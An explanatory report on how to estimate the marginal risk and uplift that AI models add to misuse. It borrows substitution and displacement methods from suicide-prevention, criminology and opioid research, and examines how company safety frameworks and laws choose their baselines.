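# Estimating how much AI adds to misuse: methods from means-restriction and substitution research

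## Why the effect of an AI tool depends on its substitutes

Scammers use AI models to draft messages, hackers use them to write malicious software, and some people use them to make sexual images of others without their consent. Governments and AI companies also worry that a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Counting such cases does not measure how much harm the model added, because that depends on what the same person would have done without it. A scammer who already has a working script loses little when a chatbot refuses to write a new one, while a scammer who cannot write a convincing letter in English may have to give up scamming.

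An AI tool adds to harm only to the extent that its misusers would have done less harm without it, either because they would have given up or because they would have turned to something that worked less well. Nobody can directly observe what they would have done. Researchers in suicide prevention, criminology and drug policy have faced the same problem for decades, and they have learned to estimate the answer from what people do when one option disappears. Their methods and several of their terms can be applied to AI with some adjustment.

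A *means* is any tool, substance, place or piece of information that someone uses to do harm. For a con artist who phones people and pretends to be a relative in trouble, a voice-cloning program is a means. *Means restriction* makes a means unavailable, weaker or harder to get, without trying to change anyone's intent. For example, the company behind the program might start to require proof that the speaker has consented. The con artist might then switch from phone calls to text messages, which is *substitution* (using another means), or make the same calls with a rival company's program, which is *displacement* (committing the same act in another place, on another platform or against another target). Displacement can be over a very short distance. *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters*, a POP Center guide for crime analysts, reports that when New York City police sent narcotics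 teams into several neighbourhoods in the early 1990s, dealers moved from the kerb into the foyers of apartment buildings.

Three more terms come from the debate about AI. *Uplift* is the increase in a person's ability to do harm that comes from access to an AI system. If the con artist fools one listener in ten with the cloned voice and one in fifty without it, the gap is the uplift. The *baseline* is the comparison case, meaning what the person would have without that system, here a telephone and some acting talent. *Marginal risk* is the risk with a given AI system minus the risk in a stated comparison case, for instance the money a country loses to such calls each year beyond what it would lose if nobody could clone a voice. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a method that first estimates the baseline risk, with no language model in the scenario, from historical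 frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the model adds. Uplift can be large while marginal risk is small if few of the people who gain an ability use that ability to do harm.

### The argument over switching

Criminologists have studied displacement most closely in suicide. The pessimistic view, called the substitution hypothesis, is that a person who loses access to one method will use another. Most people seem to find this obvious. For *Belief in the Inevitability of Suicide*, Miller, Azrael and their colleagues asked 2,770 Americans what would have happened to the more than 1,000 people who had died at a well-known bridge if it had had a barrier. Thirty-four per cent thought that all of them would have found another way, and a further 40% thought that most would.

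*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* (Sarchiapone, Mandelli et al., 2011) gives three reasons why restricting one method can prevent deaths even when others remain available. Suicidal crises are usually short, so an obstacle may delay an attempt until the worst has passed. People also tend to prefer a particular method and do not see the others as interchangeable. Finally, if the restricted method was especially lethal, people who switch to another are more likely to survive, so restriction can save lives even if everyone switches.

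The test case was Britain, where the household gas supply gradually lost its poisonous component from the late 1950s to the 1970s, for reasons of cost, and the suicide rate fell. In 1973 a Dr Malleson suggested in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* that the country should thank the Gas Boards, not its prevention programmes. In *Suicide Prevention*, a letter to the same journal, Bagley replied that two similar curves do not establish a cause. If safer gas explained the fall, Bagley reasoned, hospitals should have seen more people survive attempts with gas. But at one hospital in the south of England, the share of attempted suicides involving gas fell from 12.1% in 1960 to 4.8% in 1970. The test was sensible, but a surge in other kinds of attempt could have produced the same decline in share. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) examined suicide rates by age and sex, along with non-fatal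 attempts, and judged a simple causal explanation likely. Kreitman also found that suicide by other methods had generally risen, markedly in some groups.

*Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* found some switching to other methods after restrictions on pesticides, but a much larger fall in deaths overall. According to the paper, the outcome depends on how lethal the restricted method was, how lethal the person's next choice is, and how strongly the person intends to die. For AI misuse, one would similarly want to know how much the model helps, how much the next-best tool helps, and how hard the user will try.

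Criminologists had a similar but more political dispute. Edwin Sutherland, whom many regard as the father of the discipline, wrote in 1947 that supplying an opportunity was perhaps the least important way in which a situation contributes to a crime. On that view, a lock or a guard changes where and when thefts happen but not how many there are. Work that began at the British Home Office in the 1970s took the opposing position, which Ronald Clarke described in a 2012 retrospective. It held that opportunity is one of the causes of crime, so removing some opportunities should prevent some crime. The work was poorly received, and an early reviewer likened it to playing with one's toes. Critics thought crime would inevitably be displaced rather than prevented. The criminologist Geoffrey Barnes recounts that they therefore argued for social programmes, which cost more and are harder to carry out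 but address offenders' motives.

Steering-column locks provide the most instructive evidence from those years. England required them from January 1971, but only on new cars. *Displacement*, René Hesseling's 1994 review for the Dutch Ministry of Justice, reports that the proportion of new cars stolen then fell by a factor of three, while the risk to older cars almost doubled. Germany required the locks on every car, old and new, and thefts dropped at once and stayed down. Clarke saw that the two results are consistent, although each camp in the displacement debate cited one of them as support. The same device had different effects because thieves in England could switch to older cars without locks, an option that Germany's rule removed.

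Hesseling reviewed 55 publications in which researchers had looked for displacement, and concluded that it is not inevitable and is limited where it does occur. Clarke cites a later review of 102 studies of measures to reduce opportunities for crime; 68 found no displacement, and none found that it cancelled the whole benefit. These studies will have missed some displacement, because an offender can switch to another time, place, method, target or type of crime, or change several of these at once, and no study can track every possibility. Researchers can also make the opposite error, blaming a preventive measure for a nearby rise in crime that had other causes. Displacement also varies widely between crimes. Hesseling singles out drug dealing as extremely prone to it. Dealers in two Amsterdam streets warned each other by radio and changed their hours, corners and disguises. Fraud that someone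 relies on for income is probably more like drug dealing in this respect than like vandalism on buses.

### How marginal risk entered AI policy

People who misuse AI can fall back on *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, much as English car thieves fell back on older cars. No one can withdraw access to copies that people have already downloaded, and safeguards on later models don't affect those copies. The idea of marginal risk took hold in the debate over whether developers should release such models at all.

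By early 2024 several studies had warned that open models could help with phishing, disinformation or bioweapons. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) objected that most of these studies did not compare open models with what was already available. For example, a language model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could the internet. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They proposed six steps for assessing it: identify the threat and who would carry it out; describe the existing risk without open models; describe existing defences; give evidence of what open models add; assess how easily new defences could meet the added risk; and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They assessed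 seven published studies against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that those six studies could still be correct but were not enough on their own to show an increase in risk.

Kapoor and colleagues had to explain that "marginal" risk meant risk relative to closed models and other technology, whatever its size, because some readers took the word to mean "minor". Their paper's two worked examples illustrate this by reaching opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools and had better access to the systems in question. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. The judgement on vulnerability searches applied to the models of early 2024, and they expected such assessments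 to change as models and defences did.

The second has held up better, and it shows that an alternative does little to reduce the marginal risk of an AI tool if most misusers would never have learned to use it, even if everyone can buy it. People had used Photoshop to make such images for years, but Photoshop takes skill and patience, whereas a model that someone has already adapted to a particular victim takes almost none.

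The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, quickly adopted the idea. It built its July 2024 report on open-weight models around marginal risks and benefits, an approach most commenters supported. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded all three of the risks from closed models, from non-AI technology such as search engines, and from weights already in circulation. The agency conceded that such evidence might arrive only after a model's release, when it is too late to withdraw the model. It recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now. It also warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

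*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since adopted this wording. All three now describe their danger thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in terms of help or uplift to people with some training or modest resources. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

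### What a test score leaves out

Many evaluations measure knowledge by asking a model questions about subjects such as virology or toxic chemicals and reporting the percentage it gets right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that models now match or beat experts on many such tests, but that the effect on actual biological and chemical risk is substantially uncertain. The effect is uncertain partly because a weapon requires materials and laboratory work as well as knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, therefore says that higher accuracy on its chemical test does not by itself demonstrate operational capability.

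More fundamentally, even a perfectly realistic test would not be enough to measure marginal risk, because the score describes only the model, while marginal risk also depends on the user's alternatives. Suppose two models each answer 80% of the questions correctly. One is released when anyone can download a model that scores 79%, and the other when the best alternative is a search engine. Their uplift differs even though their scores are the same. The *Beam Model Technical Report* applies this reasoning to biological weapons. It calls the model's contribution immaterial relative to an open-weight baseline, partly because a trial with human participants showed no gain over a comparable open model. Even if that conclusion is correct, it tells us little about how much either model adds to a web search.

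*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from MIT, argues that safety testing should centre on *harmful capability uplift*, which is how much more harm a person can do with a frontier model than with the ordinary tools that existed before it. The paper argues that the usual methods all fail to measure this. Benchmarks test the model without a user. Expert raters judge the model's answers but do not try to use them. Red-teaming, in which testers try to get forbidden output from a model, stops once the output appears, and reports on it rarely cover what a motivated person could have done with a search engine.

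Their remedy is an experiment with at least three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The main measure is a ratio,

*U* = HAI / H,

where HAI is how well people perform the task with the AI and H is how well they perform it without. A value of 1 means that the model adds nothing, and a value of 5 means that people do five times as well. If people cannot do the task at all unaided, H is zero and *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. The flag is useful but crude, because it goes up whether the newly able person succeeds nearly every time or once in a thousand tries.

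In the same paper, Vaccaro and colleagues collect the limited public evidence. They list nine evaluations, of which four do not give the number of participants and only one released its data. The ratios they could compute range from 0.94, slightly worse with AI than without, to 2.5 for drafting plans to acquire bioweapons. They suggest that future studies should be large enough to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. That seems too lenient for the gravest harms, because a study designed to detect a fivefold improvement can easily miss a twofold one, and it would be important to know if AI doubled anyone's ability to plan a biological attack.

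A good trial of this kind answers the question about alternatives but is much less help with the question of persistence. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift at one point as the advantage that a *determined* user gains, and a trial more or less guarantees determination, because people in the comparison group have agreed to keep trying until their time runs out. Many real misusers would give up sooner or never start. Someone who makes a sexual image of a colleague because an app does it in a minute might never have opened Photoshop, so a trial that gives its comparison group Photoshop can understate how much the app adds. For a patient adversary, a trial can overstate AI's effect, since a person with a year to spare may achieve without AI what a participant could not achieve in an afternoon.

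## The quantity to estimate

When a company withdraws a tool that some people misuse, or blocks the harmful use, each of those people can quit, switch to a substitute, bypass the restriction, or wait and try again later. How a researcher classifies those who wait depends on how long the study lasts. A con artist who waits eight months for a rival company's program would count as having quit in a six-month study, but as having switched in a one-year study. One solution is to fix the period in advance and classify people by what they have done by the end of it. The shares who quit (*q*), switch (*s*) and bypass the restriction (*b*) then add up to 1.

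The estimate needs three more numbers. *N* is the number of people who would use the tool to do harm if it stayed available, *pₐ* is the chance that one of them succeeds with it, and *pₛ* is the chance of success with the substitute. Without a restriction there are *N·pₐ* successful cases. With one, people who bypass it still succeed at the rate *pₐ*, people who switch succeed at the rate *pₛ*, and people who quit do no harm. The difference is the harm averted:

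harm averted = *N*[(1 − *b*)*pₐ* − *s·pₛ*]

Here is an example with invented numbers. In a given year, 1,000 people would use a voice-cloning program to defraud someone, each with a 10% chance of success. The company shuts down the program. Sixty per cent of the would-be fraudsters give up, 30% turn to text messages, which work 6% of the time, and 10% find a way to keep using the program.

| Response | People | Chance of success | Successful frauds |
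|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 600 | none | 0 |
| Switch to text messages | 300 | 6% | 18 |
| Get around the restriction | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 28 |

Frauds fall from 100 to 28, so the restriction averts 72.

### The offset

Frauds with cloned voices fell by 90, from 100 to 10, but people committed 18 frauds by text message instead. The *offset* is the harm done through substitutes as a share of the fall in harm done through the restricted means, which here is 18/90, or 20%. A restriction can have a low offset and still achieve little. If 900 people had kept using the program and the other 100 had given up on fraud, the offset would have been zero, but the restriction would have averted only 10 frauds.

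Real offsets vary widely. In Sri Lanka, according to *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, deaths by poisoning fell from 42 per 100,000 people in the mid-1990s to 11 in 2010–12. Deaths by the main alternative rose from 3 per 100,000 in the mid-1970s to 8. Even if substitution explains that whole rise, the offset is only about 16%. In the United States, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin replaced it in August 2010 with a version that was harder to misuse. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) found that heroin deaths began climbing the next month, and that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented, an offset of about 100%.

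Under the formula, the offset cannot exceed *pₛ/pₐ*, which is 60% in the invented example, because people who quit or bypass the restriction do not also switch. An offset of 100% therefore means either that the substitute was at least as deadly as the original for the people who switched, or that it also drew in people who had never used the original.

Criminologists use a close relative of the offset. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, presented the *weighted displacement quotient* for schemes that protect one area and may push crime into the next. It divides the change in the surrounding area by the change in the protected area, with both expressed relative to a comparison area so that a general trend in crime does not distort the result. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the protected area, rise from 50 to 58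 around it, and stay at 200 in the comparison area. The quotient is

(58/200 − 50/200) / (60/200 − 100/200) = −0.2,

so a fifth of the reduction reappeared nearby. A positive value would mean that the surrounding area had benefited too. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* pairs the quotient with a count of the crimes prevented across both areas, here 40 − 8 = 32.

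### Why a trial gives a different answer

Suppose researchers recruit volunteers, give half of them the cloning program and half of them text messages, and find success rates of 10% and 6% in a safe imitation of the fraud. (A later section covers real trials.) Multiplying the gap of four percentage points by 1,000 people suggests that closing the program would avert 40 frauds. That would be right if everyone switched. But each person who quits takes away the full ten points, and each person who bypasses the restriction takes away nothing. The trial's figure falls short of the true one by

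*N*[*q·pₛ* − *b*(*pₐ* − *pₛ*)],

which in the example is 36 − 4 = 32, exactly the gap between 40 and 72.

A trial alone understates a restriction's effect when many people give up. When many get around the restriction, the expression turns negative and the trial overstates the effect. If only 10% give up, 20% switch and 70% keep using the program, the restriction averts 18 frauds, less than half the trial's estimate.

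Even a little bypassing can matter when the potential damage is large. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* includes a calculation for AI models that can carry out a complete attack on a simulated corporate network. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut misusers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be if anyone could sign up. That figure depends on assumptions the paper describes as illustrative. If it were right, a restriction that left more than 1.5% of misusers with full access would miss the target, even if all the others gave up.

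Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, bring quitting into the calculation through time. They assume *a* attempts a year, with expected damage *D* from each success. People differ in how long they will persist, which a probability density *f*(*t*) describes, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who puts in time *t*. The uplift from an AI assistant is then

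*aD* ∫ [*p*_with(*t*) − *p*_without(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Safeguards work by slowing people down. Someone who must spend 40 hours getting past an assistant's refusals reaches any given chance of success 40 hours later, and some people will have stopped by then. However, the model holds the number of attempts fixed and counts an attempt only if a person spends more than two weeks on it. This suits the rare, large-scale harms that Clymer and colleagues have in mind, but it would miss most people who misuse a tool only because it is quick.

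The number of attempts deserves as much attention as the chance of success. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They call a rise in the chance of success *efficacy uplift*, a rise in the quantity of attacks *volume uplift*, and the ability to reach richer or better-defended victims *target uplift*. A trial with a fixed group of participants and a fixed task measures only efficacy uplift. In their models, no single factor dominated the increase in risk. Most of their estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, so they are weak evidence about actual crime. Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, and they disagreed far more about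 attackers, attempts and damage than about chances of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, but it also suggests that the quantities a trial leaves out are the ones experts estimate least reliably.

The formula also assumes that everyone has the same chance of success. People who give up easily were probably less likely to succeed anyway, and if so, the restriction averts fewer than 72 frauds. A later section corrects for this by estimating each group separately.

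### When the substitute does less damage

So far, one success has counted the same as any other. Let *hₐ* be the average harm from a success with the tool and *hₛ* the average harm from a success with the substitute. Then

harm averted = *N*[(1 − *b*)*pₐhₐ* − *s·pₛhₛ*].

Suppose text messages fool people as often as cloned voices do, 10% of the time, but victims hand over half as much money. A trial that recorded only whether the fraud worked would show no difference between the two, which would suggest that closing the program is pointless. With the same shares as before, the 300 people who switch to text messages commit 30 frauds, which do as much damage as 15 voice-clone frauds. The restriction still averts the equivalent of 75 of the original 100 frauds.

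A substitute can also do more damage than the method it replaces. This is one reason to measure harm in money or deaths where possible, and to treat a count of successful attempts as a stand-in for those measures.

### Ratios and differences

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to express uplift as a ratio partly because a ratio has no units, which allows comparisons between studies that measure different things, such as accuracy and speed. But a ratio alone is not enough to estimate how much harm to expect. Among 10,000 people who try, a model that doubles the chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02% adds one success, while a model that doubles it from 20% to 40% adds 2,000.

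*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same point by noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) reports that as one method of suicide spread in England and Wales between 1975 and 1992, the death rate from it roughly tripled in both sexes. But the absolute increase was about nine times as large among men (3.7 per 100,000) as among women (0.4 per 100,000, from 0.2 to 0.6).

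Ratios work poorly when the unaided success rate is very low or high. When almost nobody succeeds unaided, one lucky participant in the comparison group can halve the ratio. When more than a fifth of people succeed unaided, a fivefold rise is impossible, so a warning threshold set at that level could never be reached. Crime analysts had a similar problem with the weighted displacement quotient. In *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, Wheeler (2018) said that confidence intervals cannot be calculated for the quotient and proposed a statistic based on differences, for which they can.

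A small difference in success rates can matter more than a large one if each success does more harm, as when the single extra success in 10,000 is an epidemic and the 2,000 are stolen passwords. Comparing them means multiplying each difference by the number of people who try and by the harm each success does. Readers can do this if a study publishes both success rates, but not if it publishes only their ratio.

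### What a model adds and what a restriction removes

People who argue about AI misuse often confuse what one model adds, what AI as a whole adds, and what a restriction imposed now would remove. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that phone fraud would cost a country $20 million a year without AI, $90 million with every model except the newest, and $100 million with all models. The newest model then adds $10 million a year, and AI as a whole adds $80 million. Withdrawing the newest model today might save only $6 million a year, if some fraudsters keep using scripts they have already written with it.

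The contributions of separate models also need not add up to the contribution of AI. If two equally good models are on sale and either would serve a fraudster's purposes, withdrawing only one changes nothing, because the fraudster can use the other, but withdrawing both changes a great deal. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its model adds no risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the baseline rises with each release and nobody notices the total risk rising.

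The third quantity, what a restriction would remove, differs from the other two because taking a means away does not simply undo the effects of introducing it. OxyContin is the best-documented case. When it came on the market in 1996, five states required doctors to use special triplicate forms for such drugs, and about half as much of it reached those states. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2019) found that overdose deaths then grew much more slowly there, although these states had started with higher rates. *Opioid Prescriptions Can Lead to Misuse and Poor Job Performance*, a summary from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the other states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths a year on average from 1996 to 2017 if their initial exposure had been as low.

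Evans and colleagues found that heroin cancelled the short-run gain from the harder-to-misuse version of OxyContin introduced in 2010, and over a longer period the outcome was worse. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, compared states where more people had misused OxyContin before the change with states where fewer had. Overdose deaths later rose more in the first group, both overall and for deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine. Powell and Pacula conclude that the change pushed users into illegal markets, which then grew and developed new products. Anything else that brought fentanyl to those same states after 2010 could produce a similar pattern, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. If they are right, the long-run offset was above 100%, which is possible under the simple formula only if the substitute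 does more harm or new people join in.

When a means first appears, it can also draw in people who would not have used another. Thomas and colleagues studied three methods of suicide as they became popular, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan, and found that overall suicide rates generally rose too. Among men in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, deaths by the new method rose by 7.4 per 100,000 while deaths by all other methods fell by only 0.9, so most of the added deaths do not seem to have replaced others. The evidence from Taiwan is harder to interpret because the suicide rate was already climbing and there was a recession. *Regional Changes in Charcoal-Burning Suicide Rates in East/Southeast Asia* found that the method that spread in Taiwan was associated with a higher overall rate in Hong Kong as well, but partly replaced other methods among Japanese men.

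An AI tool could have similar lasting effects. By the time a company withdraws an app for making sexual images of real people, some people who would never have thought of making them may have seen others do it, which raises *N*. Users may have learned techniques that they can apply with other software, which raises *pₛ*. If the model was open-weight, copies remain, which raises *b*. The copies can also become more dangerous. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that further training after release can weaken a model's protections. In all these ways, a restriction removes less harm than the tool's arrival added. A restriction can temporarily remove more harm than the tool added if the older alternatives have declined. A fraud ring that dismissed its English-speaking writers when it started using a chatbot would be worse off after losing the chatbot than it was before adopting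 it, at least until it hired new writers.

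## Choosing what to compare with

The same AI model can seem to add a great deal of risk or none at all, depending on the baseline. Suppose a company tests whether people with no training can use its new model to write a working piece of malicious software in a day, and 12% succeed. The company then gives similar groups of people other tools. With invented results, the comparisons might look like this:

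| Baseline | Success with the baseline | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| The internet, without AI | 2% | 10 points |
| The best tools of 2023 | 4% | 8 points |
| The company's previous model | 9% | 3 points |
| The best open-weight model | 10% | 2 points |
| A competitor's model | 12% | nothing |

All five differences are correct, but they bear on different decisions.

The internet without AI is the natural baseline for a government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has added to misuse, because a government can restrict every model at once. A company deciding whether to withdraw one model would overestimate the benefit if it used this baseline, because most people who lose the model will turn to another model rather than a search engine. It is also harder for researchers to set up a comparison group that has only the internet without AI, now that search engines return answers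 written by AI.

A company's own previous model is a good baseline for deciding whether an upgrade needs new tests or stronger safeguards. The comparison is easy to make and fairly reliable, because the company has full access to both models. But it shows only that the new model is not much more dangerous than the old one, and the old one may already have been too dangerous.

Open-weight models are a more stable baseline than commercial models because no one can withdraw them. They suit a developer deciding whether to release another open-weight model or how strictly to guard a closed one. The comparison misleads if potential misusers could not find the open model or get it running. It also goes out of date because open models keep catching up with closed ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns developers of open models against comparing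 each release only with the last open release, which it calls a slippery slope. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends also comparing with the best closed models, and testing most intensively any open release that exceeds them. An open model that only equals a closed one still adds some risk, because the closed model's owner can ban a user or repair a safeguard after release.

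A competitor's model is the right baseline for judging whether a stricter safeguard on our own model would change anything now, but it is a poor basis for longer-term plans because the competitor might fix its safeguards next week.

The world at a fixed date is the best baseline for tracking the total over time, but it is little help in measuring what a single release adds. In the table, using the 2023 baseline means attributing eight points to the new model, although anyone able to run the best open-weight model already had six of them.

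Some evaluations instead use human experts as the baseline. This comparison measures how capable the model is, but it measures uplift only if the misuser could otherwise have hired the expert.

In most cases, a baseline should include whatever the decision-maker cannot change. A company has to take its rivals' models as given, but a regulator does not. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* leaves open whether a company's baseline should include its own existing models. Under this rule it should not, because the company could withdraw them or guard them better.

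### What companies and laws compare with

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards each one calls for. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined how these frameworks use marginal risk. The brief, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, counted thirteen organisations with a published framework in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to competitors' models in their frameworks, explicitly or by implication. Amazon's framework is the weakest case because it compares a model with public research and existing tools such as internet search, which might not include other companies' models.

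The practice spread quickly. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a similar clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. The clause requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm that the rival's model exists and lacks comparable safeguards, judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

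Three of the six companies published new documents in 2026. All three now define at least one threshold by comparison with a world that has no advanced AI or only older AI.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new legal requirements, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The first tier has no date and covers models that offer little advantage over public information or search engines. Because public information grows every year, the first tier's baseline changes while the second tier's stays fixed. The clause about rivals also still seems to apply, since OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

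Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, uses 2023 as the baseline year for one threshold. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains that "otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

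The same policy goes further than the others on rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the company has separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to doing the latter unilaterally. If the risk from the industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, how that affected its judgement, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve it.

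Comparisons with rivals can also lead Anthropic to tighten its safeguards. If it has a clear lead with a model able to automate AI research, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival with such a model has strong safety measures, it promises to match them. These promises apply only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, which it concedes it will often lack. The policy sets no similar standard of evidence for going ahead because rivals are dangerous too, so Anthropic could still use that argument when the evidence is too weak to trigger its promises.

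Meta's framework of February 2025 had the most permissive test of the six. A model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model, so two equally dangerous models could both pass. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in April 2026, the main test is whether a model would "substantially contribute", meaning that it is a material factor. Several of its scenarios for cyberattacks compare cost and time with what is feasible without frontier AI. This is a much better test, though Meta softened the consequences of failing it, changing "stop" to "develop with mitigations" and "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". The framework's definition of an uplift study also does not match the threshold. It lets the comparison group use existing AI models, so a study could find no uplift from a model that is well over the threshold.

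Google DeepMind's September 2025 version applies the comparison to security against theft. The company may protect a model less strictly if publicly available models with weaker security are about as capable. The reasoning works better here than for misuse, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a similar one is free to download. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow comparisons with open models for security, but leaves it unclear whether companies may compare themselves with competitors when setting other safeguards.

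California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses public sources other than AI foundation models as its baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already get from those sources in much the same form. A company can therefore cite a textbook or a website to excuse its model's answer, but not a rival's chatbot. The exclusion has no cut-off date, so it widens as more information goes online.

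### Whether one company's restraint matters

The companies' case for looking at rivals rests on substitution. If an equally capable model is available without safeguards, people whom one company refuses will use the other model, and the total harm stays the same. In the formula for harm averted, this means that everyone switches (*s* = 1) and the substitute works just as well (*pₛ* = *pₐ*). The restriction then averts

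*N*(*pₐ* − *pₐ*) = 0.

The steering locks of the 1970s lend this some support. In England only new cars had them, so thieves could still take older ones. In much the same way, if only one company has strict safeguards, people can still misuse other companies' models. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. This claim suits Anthropic's interests, and it is a prediction, since the company says the situation has not yet arisen.

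The result is no longer exactly zero if the assumptions change slightly. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse the model, each with a 10% chance of success. When the safeguard blocks them, 20% give up because they have never heard of the rival's model or find it too much trouble, and the rest switch to it. The safeguard then averts 20 of the 100 expected successes. If those who switch have only an 8% chance of success with the rival's model, the safeguard averts 36.

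Williams and colleagues doubt both assumptions. Misusers may not know which model is the most dangerous, and many will use the best-known one even if it is less capable. Switching from a closed model to an open one can also take computing power and technical skill. If a famous company relaxes its safeguards to match an obscure competitor, it could bring a dangerous capability to people who would never have looked for it. The frameworks do not say how the companies would estimate the number of such people.

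A company also has to know that a rival's model is as capable as its own and less well guarded, which is hard because companies struggle to assess even their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having established whether the model needed them. To assess a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be exaggerated or based on different methods. Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside, because companies keep some of them secret and different techniques can work equally well. Companies can help by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Open-weight models are the easiest to assess because anyone can download and test them.

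Companies' mistakes about their rivals' models will not cancel out, because a company under commercial pressure has reason to overrate its rivals' capabilities and underrate their safeguards. A mistaken belief can also become true. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a rival has left a dangerous model unguarded, and relaxes its own safeguards if it does. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The other companies can then correctly cite that company's model as unguarded.

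Some harms also grow with the number of people who use an unguarded model, whatever else is on the market. The clearest examples are accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault endangers its own users, most of whom would not have used the first. Misuse can grow in a similar way when people come across a harmful feature in a product they already have.

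Finally, the argument treats models as substitutes, but they can also be complements. A fraud ring might use one model to choose victims and another to talk to them, and do more damage with the pair than with either alone. Williams and colleagues think combining models would probably bring misusers at least some benefit. When it does, a second unguarded model adds risk even if it is no more capable overall than the first.

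The companies' argument is therefore strongest for skilled and patient misusers, who know what is available and can run an open model themselves. With other misusers, a company that restricts its model when others don't probably still prevents some harm, although nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

### How small increases add up

Even a company that judges its rivals perfectly can help to raise the total risk. Suppose every company follows a rule that a new model may add no more than 5% to the risk from all the models before it. After ten releases, the risk has grown by a factor of

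1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63,

an increase of 63%, although every release kept to the rule. The fifteenth release takes the total past double. Five companies that each release three models a year would reach that point within a year.

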